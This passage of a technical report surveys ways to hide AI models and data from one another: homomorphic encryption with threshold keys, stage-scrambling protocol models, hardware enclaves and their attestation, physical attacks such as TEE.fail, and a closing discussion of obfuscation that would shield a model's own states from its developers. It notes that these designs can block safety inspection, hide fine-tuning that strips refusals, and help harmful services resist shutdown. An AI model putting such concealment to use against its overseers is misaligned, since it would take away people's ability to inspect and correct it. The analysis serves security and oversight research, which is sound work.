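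With Felid, too, the developer can still read the base model's weights, W. The customer can decrypt A, B and the final block if the server sends them. If the developer keeps W secret, neither side can read the complete fine-tuned model. The developer sees only ciphertexts of what the customer trains, so it could not tell if a customer had trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

### A quorum holds the key

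In the simplest kind of threshold key, every holder has to take part in decryption. A CKKS ciphertext is a pair (a, b), and anyone who knows the secret key s can compute a·s + b to get the message. Suppose all sums wrap around at 100 and three hospitals hold secret shares of 2, 3 and 4, which add up to s = 9. If a is 5, an encryption of 7 has b = 7 − 45 = −38, which wraps to 62. To decrypt it, the hospitals multiply their shares by 5 and publish the results, 10, 15 and 20. These add up to 45, and 45 + 62 = 107, which wraps to 7, so the hospitals recover the message without any of them needing to know s.

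This toy version is flawed because anyone who sees the first hospital publish 10 can divide by 5 and learn its share. Real holders therefore add a random number small enough to leave the message readable to what they publish.

A method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 lets a smaller quorum of holders decrypt. For example, the secret could be 9, the height of the line y = 9 + 4x at x = 0. Three holders each get one point on the line, at (1, 13), (2, 17) and (3, 21). Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret. Using a curve of higher degree raises the number of holders needed.

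The HE-OFT system (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, October 2026) uses threshold keys to train a classifier that none of its owners can read. Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü consider organisations that hold data for the same task but can't pool it, such as hospitals with different patients. They judged training on ciphertexts impractical for models with roughly 100 million weights, so each organisation, or client, trains in plaintext on its own machines. Each client starts from a public model of that size and trains an adapter, which is a set of small added matrices like Felid's, and a classifier head, the final table that turns the model's output into a score for each category.

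Each client keeps its adapter. It encrypts its changes to the head and sends them to a server once, along with an encrypted count of its examples in each category. The server averages the changes in proportion to those counts. If one hospital has 90 pneumonia cases and raised a weight by 0.2, and another has 10 cases and raised the same weight by 0.6, the combined head raises it by (90 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.24. The server does this arithmetic on ciphertexts and never decrypts the result. It keeps the total counts encrypted too, because otherwise nine of ten clients could subtract their combined counts from the totals and learn the tenth's.

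No one can read the combined head unless a quorum chooses to decrypt it. It is the only secret part of the model that the clients share. For a task with 100 categories, the head contains about 77,000 numbers.

Kanpak and colleagues tested the system on four sets of texts and one set of images, with the data split among ten clients. It classified 61 to 79% of the test items correctly, depending on the task, compared with 20 to 48% for a client training alone. They deliberately split the data unevenly, so most clients had few or no examples of many categories, which particularly lowers the accuracy of training alone. A model trained on all the data in one place scored 89 to 99%. On four of the five tasks, splitting up the data reduced accuracy more than keeping the combined model secret did.

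To classify a new input, a client runs the public model locally, encrypts the output and sends it to the server. The server applies the encrypted head and finds the highest-scoring category. A quorum then re-encrypts the answer under that client's key, so the other members cannot read it.

With four categories, this takes 443 seconds on one processor core. With 100 categories, it takes 1,713 seconds, almost half an hour. Kanpak and colleagues estimate that moving the bootstrapping to an H100 would cut these times to 56 and 255 seconds. Finding the highest score under encryption takes between 96 and 99% of the time on one core. If the system returned all the scores instead, a query with four categories would take 2.6 seconds.

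The system is slow because it protects the model from its users. A client that could see the scores could work out the head exactly from 769 queries by solving linear equations. A client that sees only the winning category needs between 12,000 and 200,000 queries to build a copy that agrees with the original 90% of the time. A member organisation could therefore reconstruct much of the model without asking anyone for a key share, unless the group limits each member's queries.

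The server can cause a more serious leak. It is supposed to ask the quorum to release an encrypted category, but it could send an encrypted piece of the head instead. Kanpak and colleagues prove that the clients cannot tell the difference by looking at the ciphertext, because that would mean learning something about an encrypted message without the key, which a secure scheme rules out. With four categories, the entire head fits into one ciphertext, so a single dishonest request could reveal it. The quorum's consent protects the model only if the server is honest or someone checks its work. A checker could repeat the server's calculation and compare the two ciphertexts bit by bit, or the server could supply a zero-knowledge proof that it did the right calculation, but HE-OFT includes neither check.

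To set up the key, each holder publishes a value based on its secret share, and these values add up to the public key that everyone uses to encrypt. A holder that waits until the others have published can subtract their values from its own. This cancels their contributions and lets that holder alone decrypt everything the group encrypts. The usual remedy is for every holder to publish a commitment, a short string that fixes its value without revealing it, before anyone publishes the value itself.

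The tested version of HE-OFT also adds less random noise to the holders' shares than its security proof requires. If a dishonest client works with the server and sends the same query about 500,000 times, it can average the noise away and recover the key. Kanpak and colleagues recommend blocking repeated queries and adding much more noise, which would not slow the system down, though even the larger amount is less than the proof requires.

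### No participant holds all the weights

A group can also hide a model from its members without encrypting it. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) consider a large model that many strangers train together over the internet. The strangers supply computing power in return for a share of what users later pay. Anyone who could copy the whole model could sell access to it themselves, and the others would lose their income.

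The system cuts the model into stages, each a block of consecutive layers, and gives each participant one stage. Each participant passes its activations to whoever holds the next stage. Splitting the model is weak protection on its own, because someone could repeatedly leave and rejoin under new names, collecting the stages one by one.

The system therefore keeps changing the stages so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. For example, a model might have two stages, the first multiplying its input by 6 and the second by 5, so that the whole model multiplies by 30. If the system doubles the first number and halves the second, they become 12 and 2.5, and the model still multiplies by 30. If it later multiplies the first number by 5 and divides the second by 5, they become 60 and 0.5, and the result is still the same. A thief who copied the first stage before the later change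 and the second stage after it would have 12 and 0.5, which make a model that multiplies by 6 instead of 30.

In a real model, the first stage multiplies its last table of weights by a random matrix T, and the next stage multiplies its first table by the inverse of T. Both stages then delete T. T works best when it acts like a rotation, because rotations don't magnify rounding errors. Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to models with 0.5 and 1 billion weights, and the models predicted text as well as before.

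This adds very little overhead compared with homomorphic encryption. Changing the stages every 30 seconds made a model's answers 3% slower and used 10% more memory. Changing them every 100 steps added 1.6% to training time, and the trained models were as good as ordinary ones. But Long and colleagues simulated all the participants on a single machine, so the overhead on a real network may be different.

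A thief with mismatched stages could try to repair the model by training it further. When Long and colleagues stitched together layers of a 1-billion-weight Llama model from different times, the stitched model was no better than one with random weights. Training it to a reasonable standard took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model from scratch. For a frontier model, needing that much computation would strongly deter a small group, though perhaps not a government or a rival company.

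The protection also depends on how much of the network an attacker controls, because a thief can still combine stages collected within three consecutive time steps. Suppose there are 20 stages with 10 copies of each, and the system assigns participants to stages at random at every step. By the paper's formula, an attacker with 0.1% of the machines has less than one chance in a trillion trillion of collecting all 20 stages in a million steps, or almost a year. An attacker with 5% would expect to succeed in about an hour. The paper proposes keeping machines in the same stage and making newcomers wait, which would make theft much harder, but the calculation shows why the design needs most participants to be honest.

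This protection is very different from encryption. Someone who steals every ciphertext of an encrypted model still needs the key, but this system has no key, so 20 participants who hold different stages at the same moment can put them together. The participants also handle activations in plaintext, so the system does little to hide users' prompts from them. If a thief can get the same input to pass through the model before and after a change, comparing the activations may reveal how the stages changed. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical and easy to prevent.

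They also acknowledge that if no one can assemble the weights, no one can inspect or disable them. Safety evaluations that need the weights become impossible, and people who want to run a harmful AI service could use the design to avoid a shutdown. They suggest that a varied group of participants should monitor the model's behaviour together and publish their measurements.

### What a developer can no longer check

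Ordinary training gives engineers a steady supply of information about what is going wrong. The three systems leave different parts of it readable.

| | Felid | HE-OFT | Unextractable Protocol Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss during training | The customer, by decrypting it | Each client, for its own training | The participants who run the last stage |
| Training data | The customer | Each client, for its own data | Anyone, if the group publishes the dataset |
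| Trained weights | The customer, for the added parts; the developer, for the rest | A quorum, for the combined head; anyone, for the public model | Each participant, for its own stage |
| Answers to test questions | The customer | The client that asks | Anyone who can use the service |

The loss is the most basic of these signals. Engineers plot it during training and stop if it starts to climb. In the one-weight example, a learning rate of 0.01 set the size of each step. A rate of 0.2 would have moved w to 5.6 and raised the loss from 9 to about 61. An engineer would spot this at once, but training on Felid's server would continue, because both losses look like noise there. If no one looked at the results until the end, trying five learning rates on RTE would take a month.

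The customer could decrypt the loss after every step and report it. However, Nandakumar and colleagues point out that data owners often outsource training because they lack the skill to do it themselves. The developer has that skill but cannot see the run, while the customer, who can see it, often does not know what a healthy run looks like.

Encryption also introduces faults. Nandakumar and colleagues warn that rounding errors can build up over many steps until the network stops learning. The polynomials that replace nonlinear functions are also likely to cause trouble, because they are accurate only over a fixed range and the activations may drift out of it as the weights change. On an ordinary server, an engineer would find the layer where the numbers first went wrong. Under encryption, the engineer can't read those numbers, but could repeat the calculation and check that it gives the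 same ciphertexts. That would reveal a faulty chip or a dishonest server, but not a badly chosen range, since the repeat run would make the same mistake.

Developers also search training data for duplicates, wrong labels and test questions included by accident. The data's owner can still do this before encrypting it. Problems that appear only when someone compares data from several owners are harder to find. For example, two hospitals might use the same code for different diseases, and each hospital's records would look fine on their own.

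A malicious client can exploit this by poisoning the model, which means supplying bad training data or updates to change how the finished model behaves. Suppose a third hospital joins the two in the earlier example, claims to have 100 pneumonia cases and says it changed the weight by −10. The average falls from 0.24 to (18 + 6 − 1,000) / 200 = −4.88. If the server could read the updates, −10 would stand out from 0.2 and 0.6, but HE-OFT's server receives three ciphertexts and adds them up. Kanpak and colleagues suggest making each client prove, in zero knowledge, that its update is below a certain size, or using an averaging method that ignores outliers, but they have built neither. A size limit would also miss a small, carefully chosen change. In some of their tests, only one client had any examples of a particular category, so that client's updates alone determined how the model would recognise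 it.

Encryption makes even choosing between two versions of a model difficult. HE-OFT's clients can combine the shared head with the public model or with their own adapted models, and which works better depends on the task. When each client tested both on data it had set aside and then voted, the vote picked the better version in only 8 of 27 trials, because each client tested its adapted model on the kind of data that model handled best. Kanpak and colleagues designed a method that combines encrypted results from all the clients and reveals only the winner, and it was right in 23 of the 27. With 20 clients and 100 categories, however, this one choice took about two hours and 145 gigabytes of communication, whereas someone who could read the combined head could test both versions in minutes.

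Developers could find programming errors and a sensible learning rate by first running the same training code in plaintext on public or artificial data, but this would not reveal poisoned examples in the real data. A proof of training would not reveal them either, because it shows only that the server followed an agreed procedure, which the server can do on bad data. Training inside an enclave would give developers some of the missing information only if the approved code sent it out.

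### Opening the model later

Key holders can agree to let someone inspect an encrypted model after training. In Felid, the customer decides. In HE-OFT, a quorum could re-encrypt the combined head under an auditor's key, so that only the auditor could decrypt it. HE-OFT uses the same procedure to send a category to the client that asked for it.

Once the auditor has a readable copy, though, the quorum cannot take it back. The quorum could release less by allowing only black-box tests, or by approving a specific measurement of the weights, which the server would compute under encryption. In either case, its members would need to check that the ciphertext contains what the auditor asked for, because a request to release a test result looks the same to them as a request to release the weights.

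A server that trains on ciphertexts will normally overwrite old weights and discard old losses, so a quorum of key holders that decrypts the finished model learns nothing about how it developed during training. If investigators might later want to know when the model picked up a dangerous behaviour, the server has to save encrypted copies of the model during training, and the key holders have to keep their key shares for as long as those copies might need to be decrypted.

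A larger quorum makes it harder for the key holders to decrypt the model without permission but easier for them to lose access to it. If there are ten holders and all must take part, nine cannot decrypt anything, but one lost share locks the model permanently, and one holder can block an inspection by refusing to cooperate. If any six are enough, the group can survive the loss of four shares, but six holders could secretly decrypt the model if they also had the ciphertext, which in HE-OFT only the server has. Kanpak and colleagues measured only the version that requires everyone to take part, in which a single offline client would stop the system from answering any queries.

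A quorum drawn from several countries could be hard to assemble in an emergency, when investigators might need to open the model within hours. A smaller quorum would be quicker to assemble, but a government or a thief would also need fewer shares to open the model.

Unextractable Protocol Models have no key that would give an auditor the full weights. An auditor would need someone from every stage to hand over their weights from the same moment, or the participants would have to stop changing the stages until the auditor had collected them all. A group could agree on such a procedure in advance, but a thief could also use any procedure that lets an auditor assemble the model. Losing the model is less likely, because several participants hold copies of each stage, and every copy of some stage would have to disappear at once.

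The damage from losing a key depends on how much of the training took place under encryption. HE-OFT's clients would still have their own adapters and heads in plaintext, so they could create a new key and combine the heads again. The calculation itself takes a few minutes at most. A Felid customer would lose the added matrices and up to several days of computing, but the developer would still have the base model. If a company trained a frontier model entirely under encryption, losing the key would waste the whole investment, because the server could still run the model but no one could read its answers.

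## Sealed hardware and remote proof of what it runs

An enclave decrypts data before computing on it, so anyone who sends it data has to trust both the chip that seals the enclave and the program that runs in it. Attestation gives them some evidence about both.

### From a sealed machine to an encrypted answer

Suppose a hospital wants to run a patient's record through a secret model on a rented server.

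1. The processor reserves part of its memory for the enclave and encrypts it with a key that the operating system and the host's administrators never hold. On AI servers the enclave is usually a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the physical one with others.
2. As software loads into the enclave, the hardware computes a measurement of it, a short number that depends on every byte.
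3. The enclave creates a private key, which stays inside, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to it. The chip signs a report that covers the measurement and the public key.
4. The model owner's key server checks the report. If it approves the measurement, it encrypts the key to the weights so that only this enclave can read it, and the enclave decrypts the weights.
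5. The hospital's computer checks the report too, then encrypts the record for the enclave.
6. The enclave decrypts the record, runs the model on plaintext, and encrypts the answer for the hospital.

A toy version of a measurement starts at 0. For each piece of software, the machine multiplies the running total by 7, adds the number that represents the new piece, and keeps the last three digits. If the firmware is 12, the operating system 34 and the inference program 56, the total goes from 12 to 118 to 882. Changing the program to 57 gives 883, so the key server does not release the key. It would be easy to find other software that also gives 882 here, but real systems use hash functions such as SHA-384, for which no one knows a practical way to find a match.

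The public key has to be part of the report. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could forward a genuine report from an honest enclave, attach its own public key, and read whatever the hospital encrypted. *OpenPcc* describes an open-source system that prevents this by hashing the enclave's public key with a fresh random number and putting the result in the signed report. Obtaining a report takes about two seconds, but a client can reuse it for five minutes. The client's own checks take 1.5 milliseconds. OpenPcc's client accepts machines whose security firmware is out of date, which a more cautious hospital might not want.

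AI models mostly run on graphics chips, so the seal has to cover those too. According to NVIDIA, each Blackwell chip contains a signing key, fused in at the factory, that no software can read. The chip uses this key to sign its own report. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts traffic between the main processor and the graphics chip but leaves data in the graphics chip's memory unencrypted, on the assumption that no one can read inside the chip's package. Unlike the older Hopper generation, Blackwell also encrypts the links between graphics chips.

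Homomorphic encryption stops a server from reading a prompt even if everyone who works on it is dishonest, but an enclave doesn't protect prompts from the program running inside it. If that program copies every prompt to a disk, the chip will still sign a valid report containing the program's measurement. The hospital is then safe only if someone has worked out what the program does and refused to approve it.

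### Three parties and their secrets

Pattern Labs and Anthropic base their design on a model owner and a customer who each want to keep their secrets from the other and from the host. A system can protect the weights, the prompts or both. For example, if the host decrypts prompts before forwarding them to the enclave, the weights can stay secret, but the host can read the prompts.

The enclave runs a small program called a loader, which fetches the weights, decrypts them and runs the model. The loader handles all three parties' secrets, so each has reason to read its source code. That code therefore can't contain any secrets itself, and the same loader can serve many models.

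Security depends heavily on where the key is kept. The easiest choice is the cloud company's own key service, but then the cloud company, or an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account, could change the rules and decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave. A key server on the developer's own hardware removes that risk but is difficult to build well. The most secure option is to create and keep the key inside the enclave, which RAND's top two security levels effectively require. But some enclaves can't safely store a key between restarts, so they would have to keep running to retain it.

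Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate risks in off-the-shelf hardware and software from mistakes by the builders of a particular system. Off-the-shelf parts could contain design flaws or code that someone planted at a supplier. Builders can mistakenly release keys to an enclave in debug mode, which lets an operator watch the program run. They can also forget to revoke an old enclave's access to the keys. If that enclave has a known flaw, an attacker can restart it, have it receive the weights, and use the flaw to copy them out.

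Advances in code-breaking could expose encrypted weights stolen earlier and could let an attacker forge attestation reports. OpenPcc's prototype uses older methods for its signatures and key exchange, not the newer post-quantum standards.

### The cost in speed

NVIDIA says its chips run at up to 98% of normal speed in confidential mode. In its detailed results, servers produced 1.0% to 7.5% fewer tokens per second. Other groups have measured anything from almost no slowdown to more than double the delay between tokens.

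| Measured by | Model and hardware | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5 (397 billion weights), B300 server | Throughput down 1.0 to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), four or eight B200s | Throughput down about 1.5% on four, 3% on eight |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 with standard software | Throughput down about 35 to 39% |
| Verma and Drean | Kimi K2.6, eight B300s with standard software | Delay between tokens up 49 to 118% |
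| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B, one H100 | Throughput down 15.0% and 17.5% |
| *OpenPcc* | Llama-3-8B, one H100 | Throughput down 3.8% in the median test |

These groups are independent of NVIDIA, but some have a commercial interest in the technology. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) is by employees of Confidential.ai. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which runs models in enclaves for its customers, yet they published the worst figures in the table. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) is by employees of Mozilla. It reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as a share of the speed in confidential mode, while the table gives the losses as a share of normal speed. The first token also arrived 21.8% later with the smaller model and 27.8% later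 with the larger one. Secure Boot, which makes a machine start only with signed software, was off during these tests, so a fully secured machine might perform differently.

The wide range comes mostly from software. Confidential mode hardly slows arithmetic on the graphics chip, but it slows communication with the main processor, which has to send the chip a stream of commands. Asad and Grunseid found that each command took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a test that imitated a model generating text, one step needed about 181 commands and took 6,358 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 2,644 normally. When they recorded the commands in advance and sent them as one, confidential mode added only 4% to the time. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) also traces the slowdown to the protected data path, because the same software bottleneck gave the same result on two quite different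 Blackwell machines.

Serving many users at once also reduces the delay, since the chip does more arithmetic for each command. In Verma and Drean's tests with Kimi, the delay fell from 118% for a single short request to 49% for 32 long ones. Even the worst case is tiny compared with the slowdown from homomorphic encryption.

Confidential mode also takes away some of the engineers' tools. NVIDIA's profiler, which normally times each operation on the chip, switches off most of its tracing because detailed timings could leak secrets. Asad and Grunseid had to turn on a debug mode to time individual commands. A company can troubleshoot in a debug enclave with artificial data, but faults that depend on what else a machine has been doing, like one of the faults that degraded Claude in 2025, may not reappear there.

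### Training on data the developer cannot read

Training in an enclave is practical, unlike training on ciphertexts. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10 to 13% loss of speed on eight chips, and Verma and Drean measured 18 to 32%. Verma and Drean's larger losses came from LoRA, which trains small added matrices and does less arithmetic per step but needs nearly as much communication. For Gemma 4 31B, throughput fell by 32.3% with LoRA and by 18.0% when all the weights were trained. These tests used a single server. A frontier model needs thousands of chips in many servers, and traffic between servers would slow training further, by an amount neither group measured.

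An enclave can stop a developer from copying training data directly, but the developer may still be able to recover it from the trained model. In *DLBOX* (2025), Hur, Kim and colleagues consider a start-up that rents scans from a hospital to train a diagnostic model. The start-up writes the training code and receives the weights. Even if the code runs on a sealed machine with no network connection, it could hide the scans in the weights for the start-up to extract later.

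A malicious developer can also learn about an example by comparing the model before and after training on it. In the earlier one-weight model, a single step with a learning rate of 0.01 moved w from 2 to 2.18. Anyone who saw both values could work out that the gradient was −18. If they also knew that the correct output was 9, they could solve

2 × (2x − 9) × x = −18

and learn that the secret input x was either 3 or 1.5. With many examples in each step, the gradients mix and this becomes much harder.

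DLBox runs the developer's code in an enclave and checks that every example goes through the same preparation and counts towards the loss in the same way. The examples can affect the weights only through their combined gradients. The hospital doesn't need to read the start-up's code, which the start-up may want to keep secret too. Hur and colleagues found in tests that DLBox blocked the attacks that hide data in weights or reconstruct it from gradients, and that it made training 4% slower on average. But they argue that no system can prevent all leakage, because a useful model has to retain some information about its training data.

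The start-up ends up with the whole model in plaintext and can study it freely, but only the hospital can check the scans for mistakes.

In DLBox, the developer receives a model trained on someone else's data. Workshop Labs is building a system called Silo for customers who want a model trained on their own data without letting the company read that data. Silo handles post-training, the further training that adapts an existing model, and also runs the resulting model. It uses Tinfoil's enclaves, and customers send sensitive data to fine-tune open models, according to Tinfoil (2026). Workshop Labs can inspect the original open weights, as anyone can, but not the data used to fine-tune them. If a customer's model starts giving strange answers, the company may have to ask the customer what was in the data.

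### Sending weights to a customer's building

Enclaves also let a developer put secret weights on machines that it doesn't control. Some governments and companies insist on running models in their own data centres, where a contract alone can't stop them from copying the weights. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI as using NVIDIA chips to protect weights in such settings. According to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, Red Hat and Tinfoil are investigating a similar approach, in which the weights are sent in encrypted software packages.

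In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published an open standard for this purpose, the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* explains how it works. The developer signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet. To get the weights, a machine requests a single-use challenge from a key server, and its processor signs a report containing the challenge, the measurement of its software and a key for receiving secrets. Some models also require a report from the graphics chip. The server checks that the signatures are valid and unrevoked and that the report is fresh. It then encrypts the weights' key so that only that enclave can decrypt it. The developer can later withdraw access, although a machine that already has the key might keep running until it needs to request it again.

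OPAQUE says it carried out this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds. The public demonstration instead runs the key server and the model's side in one ordinary program, using artificial reports and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the standard's logic but not the graphics chip's signatures, so a developer would have to test the actual machines before trusting them with valuable weights.

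A customer that receives weights in this way can test the model with any prompt but can't examine the weights or activations. A ministry that uses such a model to screen benefit claims would be unable to look inside it, even though the ministry owns the computers.

### When the developer writes the code

An enclave protects prompts from a developer only if someone else can tell what the developer's program does. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes early research on a version of the loader in which most of the serving software stays outside the trusted part and can change often. The loader accepts only programs signed by a secure Anthropic server, which checks that several engineers have reviewed them. A key server, which decides what counts as trusted, then releases the keys.

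This would make it much harder for a single engineer or a hacker to steal weights or read prompts. It wouldn't stop Anthropic as a whole, because the company could review and sign a program that records everything. Under this design, another Anthropic server also decrypts each prompt before the loader receives it. Anthropic says it is considering letting other organisations check the trusted code and run their own key servers. Anthropic would then need their agreement to use a new program.

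Publishing the source code lets outsiders look for a hidden copying function, but they also need to know that the enclave is running that code. With a reproducible build, anyone can turn the published source into exactly the same program. Ordinary build tools may insert details such as the date, so making a build reproducible takes some work. If the developer claims a measurement of 882, an outside expert can build the program from the published source, compute its measurement and compare the two. The customer's computer then accepts only an enclave that reports 882.

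The developer might still build a special version for one customer. A transparency log, a public list that allows additions but no deletions, makes this harder to hide. Customers' software refuses any enclave whose measurement is not in the log, so the developer has to publish the special version's measurement, and researchers can ask why it exists. Tinfoil's client checks a public log directly instead of asking a service that Tinfoil runs. But a log doesn't prevent a bad update, and may reveal one only after it has read some prompts.

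*OpenPcc* criticises existing private clouds on these grounds. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some requests from Apple's devices, publishes its server software in a transparency log. Outsiders can examine what is running but can't rebuild it, because only part of the source and build process is public. For Google's Private AI Compute, *OpenPcc* found neither source code nor programs to inspect, and it says the same of Anthropic's design, which was only a proposal.

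Its other main objection is that Apple makes the chips, runs the service and certifies that the chips are genuine. If Apple's certification fails or someone inside the company abuses it, customers have no outside party to check with. *OpenPcc* makes the same objection to Google, although its comparison table gives Google full marks for separating these roles. The criticism of Apple may be becoming less accurate, since NVIDIA now says its chips will help expand Private Cloud Compute, and another company would then vouch for at least part of the hardware.

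OpenPcc runs on Intel and NVIDIA chips, publishes everything needed to rebuild its software, and has Intel's verification service sign the combined report, so an OpenPcc operator can't certify its own system. Customers have to trust Intel and NVIDIA instead, and a manufacturer could in principle certify a false enclave by mistake or under a government order.

Public code also has to be readable in practice. An enclave that runs a language model contains an operating system and large software libraries, any of which could have a flaw that no reviewer notices. Most customers will leave the checks to an app, which the developer may also write. In that case an update could quietly remove the checks, so a careful customer would want an app written by someone else.

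The developer's control over updates matters most when a government wants access. If customers accept any program with the developer's signature, a government order to the developer could be enough to make the enclave start recording. If they accept only programs whose measurements appear in a public log, the developer can still comply, but the change leaves a public trace. A customer that approves every update itself can refuse the new version, though it may lose the service.

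### When the developer owns the machines

Publishing the code doesn't help if the machine's owner can open the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server. It exposed secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest enclaves, including some that sign attestation reports, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack worked even on fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. NVIDIA's protection relies on the processor's enclave, so the researchers could also make an unprotected AI workload appear protected.

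An operator with a stolen signing key could send customers a valid report and then read everything they submitted. The Weight Custody Manifest has the same weakness, because its key server can't distinguish the chip's own signature from one made with a key extracted from the chip. Until the manufacturer revokes that key, the server may release the weights to a machine with no enclave.

Intel and AMD both responded that these products are not meant to withstand attacks requiring physical access, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research does not change this position. A few weeks earlier, researchers had published two similar attacks on machines with older memory. SecurityWeek reports that software and firmware updates can't fix one of these attacks, and that Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically. Some Intel processors have a memory encryption feature that may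 offer extra protection.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier objected that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to address. His objection is fair where a company advertises that it cannot read its customers' data, because the company running the servers usually has physical access to them. The manufacturers' position is more reasonable for a customer who mainly fears hackers or curious administrators working remotely, because enclaves still make remote attacks much harder.

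The protection is therefore weakest when the enclave is meant to keep out the machine's owner. A customer that hosts a developer's secret weights in its own building has the time and access to attack the hardware, as does a developer that runs customers' prompts in its own data centre. Customers' prompts are safer if the developer rents machines from a separate cloud company, because the developer would then need that company's help to tamper with the hardware. Anthropic's design, for example, relies on its cloud providers for physical security. A key server could also release keys only to chips in buildings that an outside inspector has checked.

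A court may also order a host to hand over past conversations. OpenPcc deletes each prompt and its activations before returning the answer, and the enclave's private key is lost when the machine restarts. After a restart, a host that kept the encrypted traffic can't decrypt it. But the same private key is used for every conversation between restarts, so anyone who extracts it from a running machine can read all the traffic recorded since the last restart. Restarting more often would limit how much traffic can be read with one stolen key.

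## Hiding a model's states for the model's own sake

The systems described so far hide data to protect customers, companies or the public. A few philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether some future model might itself deserve protection from the people who built it.

### The case for privacy

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, as a person does. Most people would think it wrong to record someone's every thought without consent, even if no one used the recording. If an AI system had thoughts and cared who read them, it might have the same complaint against a developer who reads its activations. It might also have more to fear than a person would, because anyone with a readable copy of a digital mind could edit its memories or run many copies in miserable conditions.

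The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses "thought logging", or recording an AI system's most relevant beliefs, goals and probabilities over time. He wants this partly for safety. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, since a system with both "kill" and "humans" active might be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. It also matters whether the system believes something or wants it. A lender's model might represent the idea that banks often refuse loans to a certain group because it has learned that this happens, or because it aims to make it happen.

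Chalmers then asks whether thought logging would be ethical. Few people think current systems have privacy rights, because the standard view is that they are not conscious. But he thinks logging the thoughts of a conscious and fully reflective system could violate its rights, and that people would have to weigh this against the harms the logs might prevent. He leaves open how to weigh the two.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that AI developers must consider the welfare of any system with moral status. They mostly treat inspection as a way to protect such systems. Someone could imprison, copy or torment a digital mind inside a private computer without anyone else noticing, so they argue that society must be able to monitor any hardware that could run one. An AI might also create conscious beings within its own mind and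 abuse them, in which case the rules may have to cover its private thoughts.

One proposal is to inspect a computer without exposing everything on it. A digital inspector could have full access, report only whether it found a crime, and then erase its memories. Its source code could be public so that anyone could check how it works. This would limit what people learn about a mind running on the computer, but the mind could not refuse the inspection.

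### A program that contains its own key

Homomorphic encryption cannot hide a model from everyone, because someone needs a key to read its answers, and that key can also decrypt its activations. Obfuscation, which hides how a program works from the people who run it, does not need a key holder because the program can use a key that stays hidden inside it.

Ideally, an obfuscated program would leak nothing beyond what you could learn by running it. According to Communications of the ACM, a 2001 paper proved this impossible to guarantee for every program. The same paper defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which researchers have pursued since.

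The definition applies to circuits, which are programs made of logic gates with a fixed number of input bits. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) requires an efficient procedure, iO, that meets two conditions:

- For every circuit C and every input x, the obfuscated circuit gives the same output as C.
- Suppose two circuits, C₀ and C₁, have the same size and give the same output on every input. Then for every efficient test D, including one run on a quantum computer,

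|Pr[D(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ).

Here λ sets the level of security, much as the length of a key does, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of λ. This means no practical test can identify which circuit the programmer started with noticeably better than random guessing.

For example, 3(x + 2) and 3x + 6 each use one multiplication and one addition, and they always give the same answer. Someone given an obfuscated version of one cannot tell which of the two it came from, but they can still run it on 0 and 1, get 6 and 9, and work out what it computes. Similarly, obfuscating a language model would not stop someone from training an imitation on its answers.

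iO would be easy with unlimited time. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes how you could list every circuit with the same size and function as yours and publish the first in alphabetical order. Both formulas above would then produce the same circuit, so no one could tell from it which formula you started with. But the search would take far too long for any useful program.

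*A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) notes that Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is as good as any obfuscation can be. It still doesn't guarantee that a particular secret stays hidden, because if every circuit that computes the same function reveals the secret, the obfuscated one will too. Anyone who puts a key inside an obfuscated program therefore needs a separate proof that no one can extract it.

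### Christiano's sealed home

In *Secure homes for digital people*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes using obfuscation to protect human-like minds that run on computers. Each mind would live in a simple virtual home where it could control its surroundings, decide whom to hear from, keep private records and pause itself. Someone would obfuscate the mind and the home together, then destroy any unprotected copies.

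A circuit runs once and stops, while a mind keeps going. Christiano therefore obfuscates a controller that advances the mind one step at a time. If C is the original program and S[t] is its state at step t, each step computes

(S[t+1], output[t]) = C(S[t], input[t]).

For a language model, the state could include the weights and the cache of earlier tokens, and each step could produce one new token. The operator stores the state only in encrypted form, with a digital signature that shows it came from the controller. To advance the mind, the operator gives the controller this state and a new input. The controller contains the secret key and does the following:

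1. It checks the signature and stops if the state is not genuine.
2. It decrypts the state.
3. It runs C for one step.
4. It encrypts and signs the new state.
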